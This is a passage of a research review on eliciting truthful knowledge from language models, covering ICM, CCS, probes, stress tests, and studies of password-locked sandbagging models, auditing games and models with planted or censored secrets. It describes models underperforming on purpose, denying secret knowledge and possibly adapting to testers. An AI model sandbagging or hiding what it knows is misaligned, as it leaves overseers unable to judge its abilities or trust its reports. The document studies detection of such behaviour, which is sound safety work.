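A set of labels can score high on mutual predictability just by giving every example the same label. If all four claims are marked true, the model might predict each label with a probability of 0.95, which raises P to about −0.2. The logical check rules this out, because lying can't be both more and less harmless than honesty. When the researchers removed this check in one task, choosing the better of two assistant responses, the search almost always ended with identical labels.

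The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and relabels any pair that now conflicts. It keeps the change if U rises, and sometimes even if U falls, though less often as the search goes on. This lets it correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

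| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM and CCS aren't fully comparable, because ICM retrains the whole model while CCS only adds a probe. Each human label in the last row came from one person, whereas each test label combined four people's votes.

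ICM can only find concepts that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM's accuracy was no higher than chance. Nobody could have inferred the preference for the sun from those instructions, so the result mostly reflects a limit of all methods without labels rather than a flaw in ICM's search.

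### The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM could replace human labels in training a real assistant. They had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks.

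The two assistants did about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better for those two subjects, which have clear right answers.

A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants' responses as similar in quality. This doesn't show that either assistant was more truthful. The results were weakest in the subjects where answers are easiest to check, but developers don't need a method that works without labels in those subjects.

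### From easy questions to hard ones

*Easy-to-hard generalization* uses correct labels only for easy questions. In one version, a program labels simple comparisons of two numbers, such as "Fifty-two is larger than sixty-one", as true or false. Researchers record the model's activations for each statement, train a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and then apply the unchanged probe to something much harder, such as a page of mathematical working.

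This works if the model represents the truth of number comparisons and of mathematical arguments in the same way. Even then, the probe may detect what people believe instead of what is true.

Labelled probes don't always work even on ordinary questions. *Circe* (2026) tested two existing probes on answers that Llama 3 8B had written itself, in four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. It measured them by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The two probes scored between 0.46 and 0.58. One of them did badly even on the questions used to train it, because it was trained on prepared answers instead of the model's own. Three methods that use no labels, including one the paper introduced, scored above 0.55 on every test, though 0.55 is only slightly better than guessing.

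### Stress tests

Most tests of these methods use convenient data, in which truth is usually the most prominent difference between examples, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these conveniences and tested CCS, easy-to-hard probes and several related methods on them. In place of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and labels examples about as accurately, by repeatedly showing the model its own earlier labels.

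For the experiments on *prominent features other than truth*, they used Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem from GSM8K. The researchers then made one of the two solutions, chosen at random, stand out:

- The prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.
- The solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy.
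- The solution was in the past or future tense. Most stayed within two points.

The professor's opinion may have done the most harm because it has the most influence on the model. Two other datasets used naturally occurring features. LIAR contains political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which are unrelated in this dataset. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, prompts asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method but one produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Clear instructions were therefore not enough to direct the methods to the right feature.

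The tests with *unbalanced data* resemble a search for rare dangers, where nearly all the available examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues collected 3,438 sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They trained the methods on data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The imbalance can't affect this probe because it never uses the unbalanced data.

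The score of 0.87 is surprisingly high for a probe trained only to compare numbers, but part of it may come from an unintended pattern in the data. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could score higher by recognising that model's style.

Imbalance should be a particular problem for CCS, which removes the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" by subtracting a separate average from the texts containing each word. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false. CCS did get much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when they were all wrong, although the same reasoning applies. The researchers found this surprising and did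 not explain it.

For *questions without an answer*, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low truth scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. They measured this by the share of all the variation in scores that comes from within the mathematics:

C = ½Var(G) / Var(X),

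where G is the set of mathematics scores and X is an equal mixture of mathematics and political scores. If the mathematics scores are +10 or −10 and the political scores are +1 or −1, in equal numbers, C is 0.99. If both kinds of score are +10 or −10, C is 0.5.

Every method scored below 0.6 on Llama 3.1 70B, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happened. Some methods learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of true from false. The substitute for ICM marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Real questions with no right answer would probably differ less from questions that have one than political opinions differ from school mathematics, so these results may not apply to them. But a user who saw only the confident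 scores would not know that some of the questions had no right answer.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues also tried to repair the methods. One remedy trains the probe to be consistent on the unlabeled hard questions, as in CCS, and correct on the labeled easy ones. The hard questions are meant to reveal which features are prominent, and the easy ones to rule out those unrelated to truth.

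The other remedy is to combine many probes, on the theory that at least one will detect the truth even if the most prominent feature is something else. The researchers used 128 or 256 probes, some random and others taken from the directions in which the activations vary most. They weighted the probes either by agreement with the majority or by accuracy on the easy questions.

Combining probes from the directions of greatest variation worked on LIAR, where the labels followed accuracy more than political leaning, but failed on Civil Comments. Neither remedy worked reliably across the tests. Weighting by agreement can fail if most of the probes have found the same wrong feature.

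An earlier paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), proposed changing how CCS adjusts the activations to stop it from finding the wrong feature. When Canavan and colleagues applied this change to the problems with the professor's opinion, it also barely improved accuracy.

### Models with a known split between truth and output

In all these experiments, a wrong answer could mean that the method failed or that the model hadn't learned the answer. To separate the two, researchers can build a model that they know has learned the answers. Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic mistakes when it names Bob, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

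They then trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. The probes could have learned to predict either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, which are the same for Alice but not for Bob. Most of the probes on the models' middle layers predicted the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and the untruthful contexts.

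A harder test used only easy questions for Alice and only hard ones for Bob, where "easy" might mean adding a small number. The researchers calculated the recovered share as

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes sets the floor, with an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on the truth sets the ceiling, with 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. This is some of the best evidence that a probe trained on easy questions can identify the truth on harder ones even when the model's output is false.

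However, the result depends on which layer the probe reads. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct one. Researchers with no withheld answers to check against could have chosen such a layer without noticing, though Mallen and colleagues give a rule for choosing an earlier one.

CCS did worse than probes trained with labels. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. This is disappointing because the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can learn directly from the hard questions.

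Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without correcting them. They recorded the normal range of activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method could work even when nobody can recover the truth, since a warning alone would prompt users to look more closely.

These models were trained to give the correct labels for Alice as well as the wrong ones for Bob. This may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in a model that had never been trained to give the correct labels.

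### Missing ability and withheld ability

A model that solves 20% of the problems in a programming test may be unable to solve the rest, or the testers may not have found the prompts that would get it to solve them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. The prompt can't supply the ability, as a French dictionary would in a test of French vocabulary. Under this definition, one successful prompt shows that a model has an ability, but failed prompts can't show that it lacks the ability, however many are tried, because another prompt might still work.

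The distinction matters for safety tests because a model that does badly on purpose (*sandbagging*) could appear too weak to be dangerous. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the password to measure what the models could do, then tried to restore that performance without the password.

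Training on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Examples from one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. But examples from a subject where no performance was hidden were not very effective.

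Poor examples limited what training could recover. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password. More examples did not close the gap. Training a locked model on answers from the model it was imitating slightly improved its performance on two of the four tasks, so even bad examples may weaken the lock a little.

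If nobody can write good demonstrations, testers can use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors in programs. It worked poorly in mathematics when the weak model was so bad that the locked model almost never gave a correct answer to reward.

Both kinds of training need someone who can recognise a correct answer, either to write or select the demonstrations or to give the rewards. Random rewards have raised some models' scores, but not reliably across models. The hardest abilities to recover would therefore be those that people can neither demonstrate nor check.

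### Telling sandbaggers from weak models

The UK AI Security Institute and others ran a contest to test whether people can recognise sandbagging when they don't know which models are doing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which one team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on some tests unless given a password, and the other three did not sandbag. Some of the five also had harmless behaviours meant to mislead the other team, such as switching languages or using double negatives.

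The second team first had 160 working hours to examine the models using their answers, different prompts and probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabeling all three normal models as sandbaggers. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because they were trained to imitate a real weaker model. Probes gave useful warnings about one sandbagger but also reacted to the double negatives.

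The team then had another 80 hours and could train the models. One correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. This helped the team find the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two models correctly, because a demonstration sometimes improved the innocent models as well. A rising score may mean that a model was hiding its ability or that the example helped it with the task. A score that stays low is also inconclusive, because the training may have failed to bring out a hidden ability.

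Training the models on tests where they weren't sandbagging did not stop them from sandbagging on other tests, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' result. Developers therefore can't count on bringing out a hidden ability by training a model on a different, easily checked task that it already does without sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of investigators, so they give no general success rates. They still recommend training on correct demonstrations as a precaution, because developers can try to remove sandbagging without first proving that it is there.

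Newer experiments still use passwords, and some lock the ability more strongly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes models whose training changed their internal activations as well as their answers when the password was missing. Its method compares a model's internal activity when it is being honest with its activity when it is sandbagging. To make the model honest, the researchers used a technique that only partly restores the ability. Supplying the password would have been easiest, but it would have made the test unrealistic, because a tester who knew the password would not need the method.

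### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can hide a fact in a model in much the same way. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

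A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. In the most effective methods, the researchers began a message, either the user's or the reply, and had the model with the secret continue it. With these methods, the guesser was right more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on gender, where a random guess would be right half the time. Most methods did poorly on the secret word. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

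An earlier draft reported better results for the methods that read activations. The researchers had trained the secret-word model almost entirely on conversations about the secret, which left traces of the word throughout its activations and made it easy to find. For the later version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, and these methods became less effective.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying secrets that nobody had planted for an experiment. Language models from Chinese developers often refuse to discuss events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false claims about them, but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 90 questions on such topics.

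Several methods made the answers more truthful, including showing the model examples of truthful answers and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. The best ones also worked on larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the false answers, but detecting them was easier. A censored model asked to judge its own answers did almost as well as an uncensored model, and probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well with less computation.

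The answer key for this experiment also came from language models. GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers kept facts that appeared at least three times and that a second model confirmed. This gave more than 1,500 facts, but any mistake the two models share would remain in the key.

### Questions that somebody could label

All these designs use questions that people, or models trained on what people have written, can already answer. A well-informed person would usually answer them correctly. Researchers can test whether a method avoids Bob's mistakes or Alice's opinions, because they know what these are and can compare them with the answer key, but they can't tell whether it reports the truth or what the best-informed people believe, because both would match the key.

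The blog posts are a partial exception, since readers could not reliably tell who wrote them. But the bloggers knew the answers, and the clues came from ordinary writing, which is common in a model's training data. A model's knowledge of physics that nobody has explained might take a very different form.

Using natural secrets introduces another kind of selection. Casademunt and colleagues could tell that the censored models had learned the facts because the models sometimes revealed them. They also preferred questions that got a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. A fact that a model never reveals can't be distinguished from a fact it never learned, so it could not be included in such a test.

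Planted secrets avoid that difficulty, but they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models had practised the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to elicit. In a small experiment with toy models, those that had learned the password from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that had learned it later. By contrast, Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so their written reasoning contained nothing suspicious. A model that had its own reasons to hide something might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the testers' methods. None of the experiments by Canavan and colleagues included a model that deliberately interfered with the method.

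Someone who uses one of these methods on questions nobody can check won't have the withheld answers that exposed its failures in the laboratory. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method has learned to detect something else, such as an unusual writing style, it will still give confident results, and its users may discover the mistake only after serious harm.
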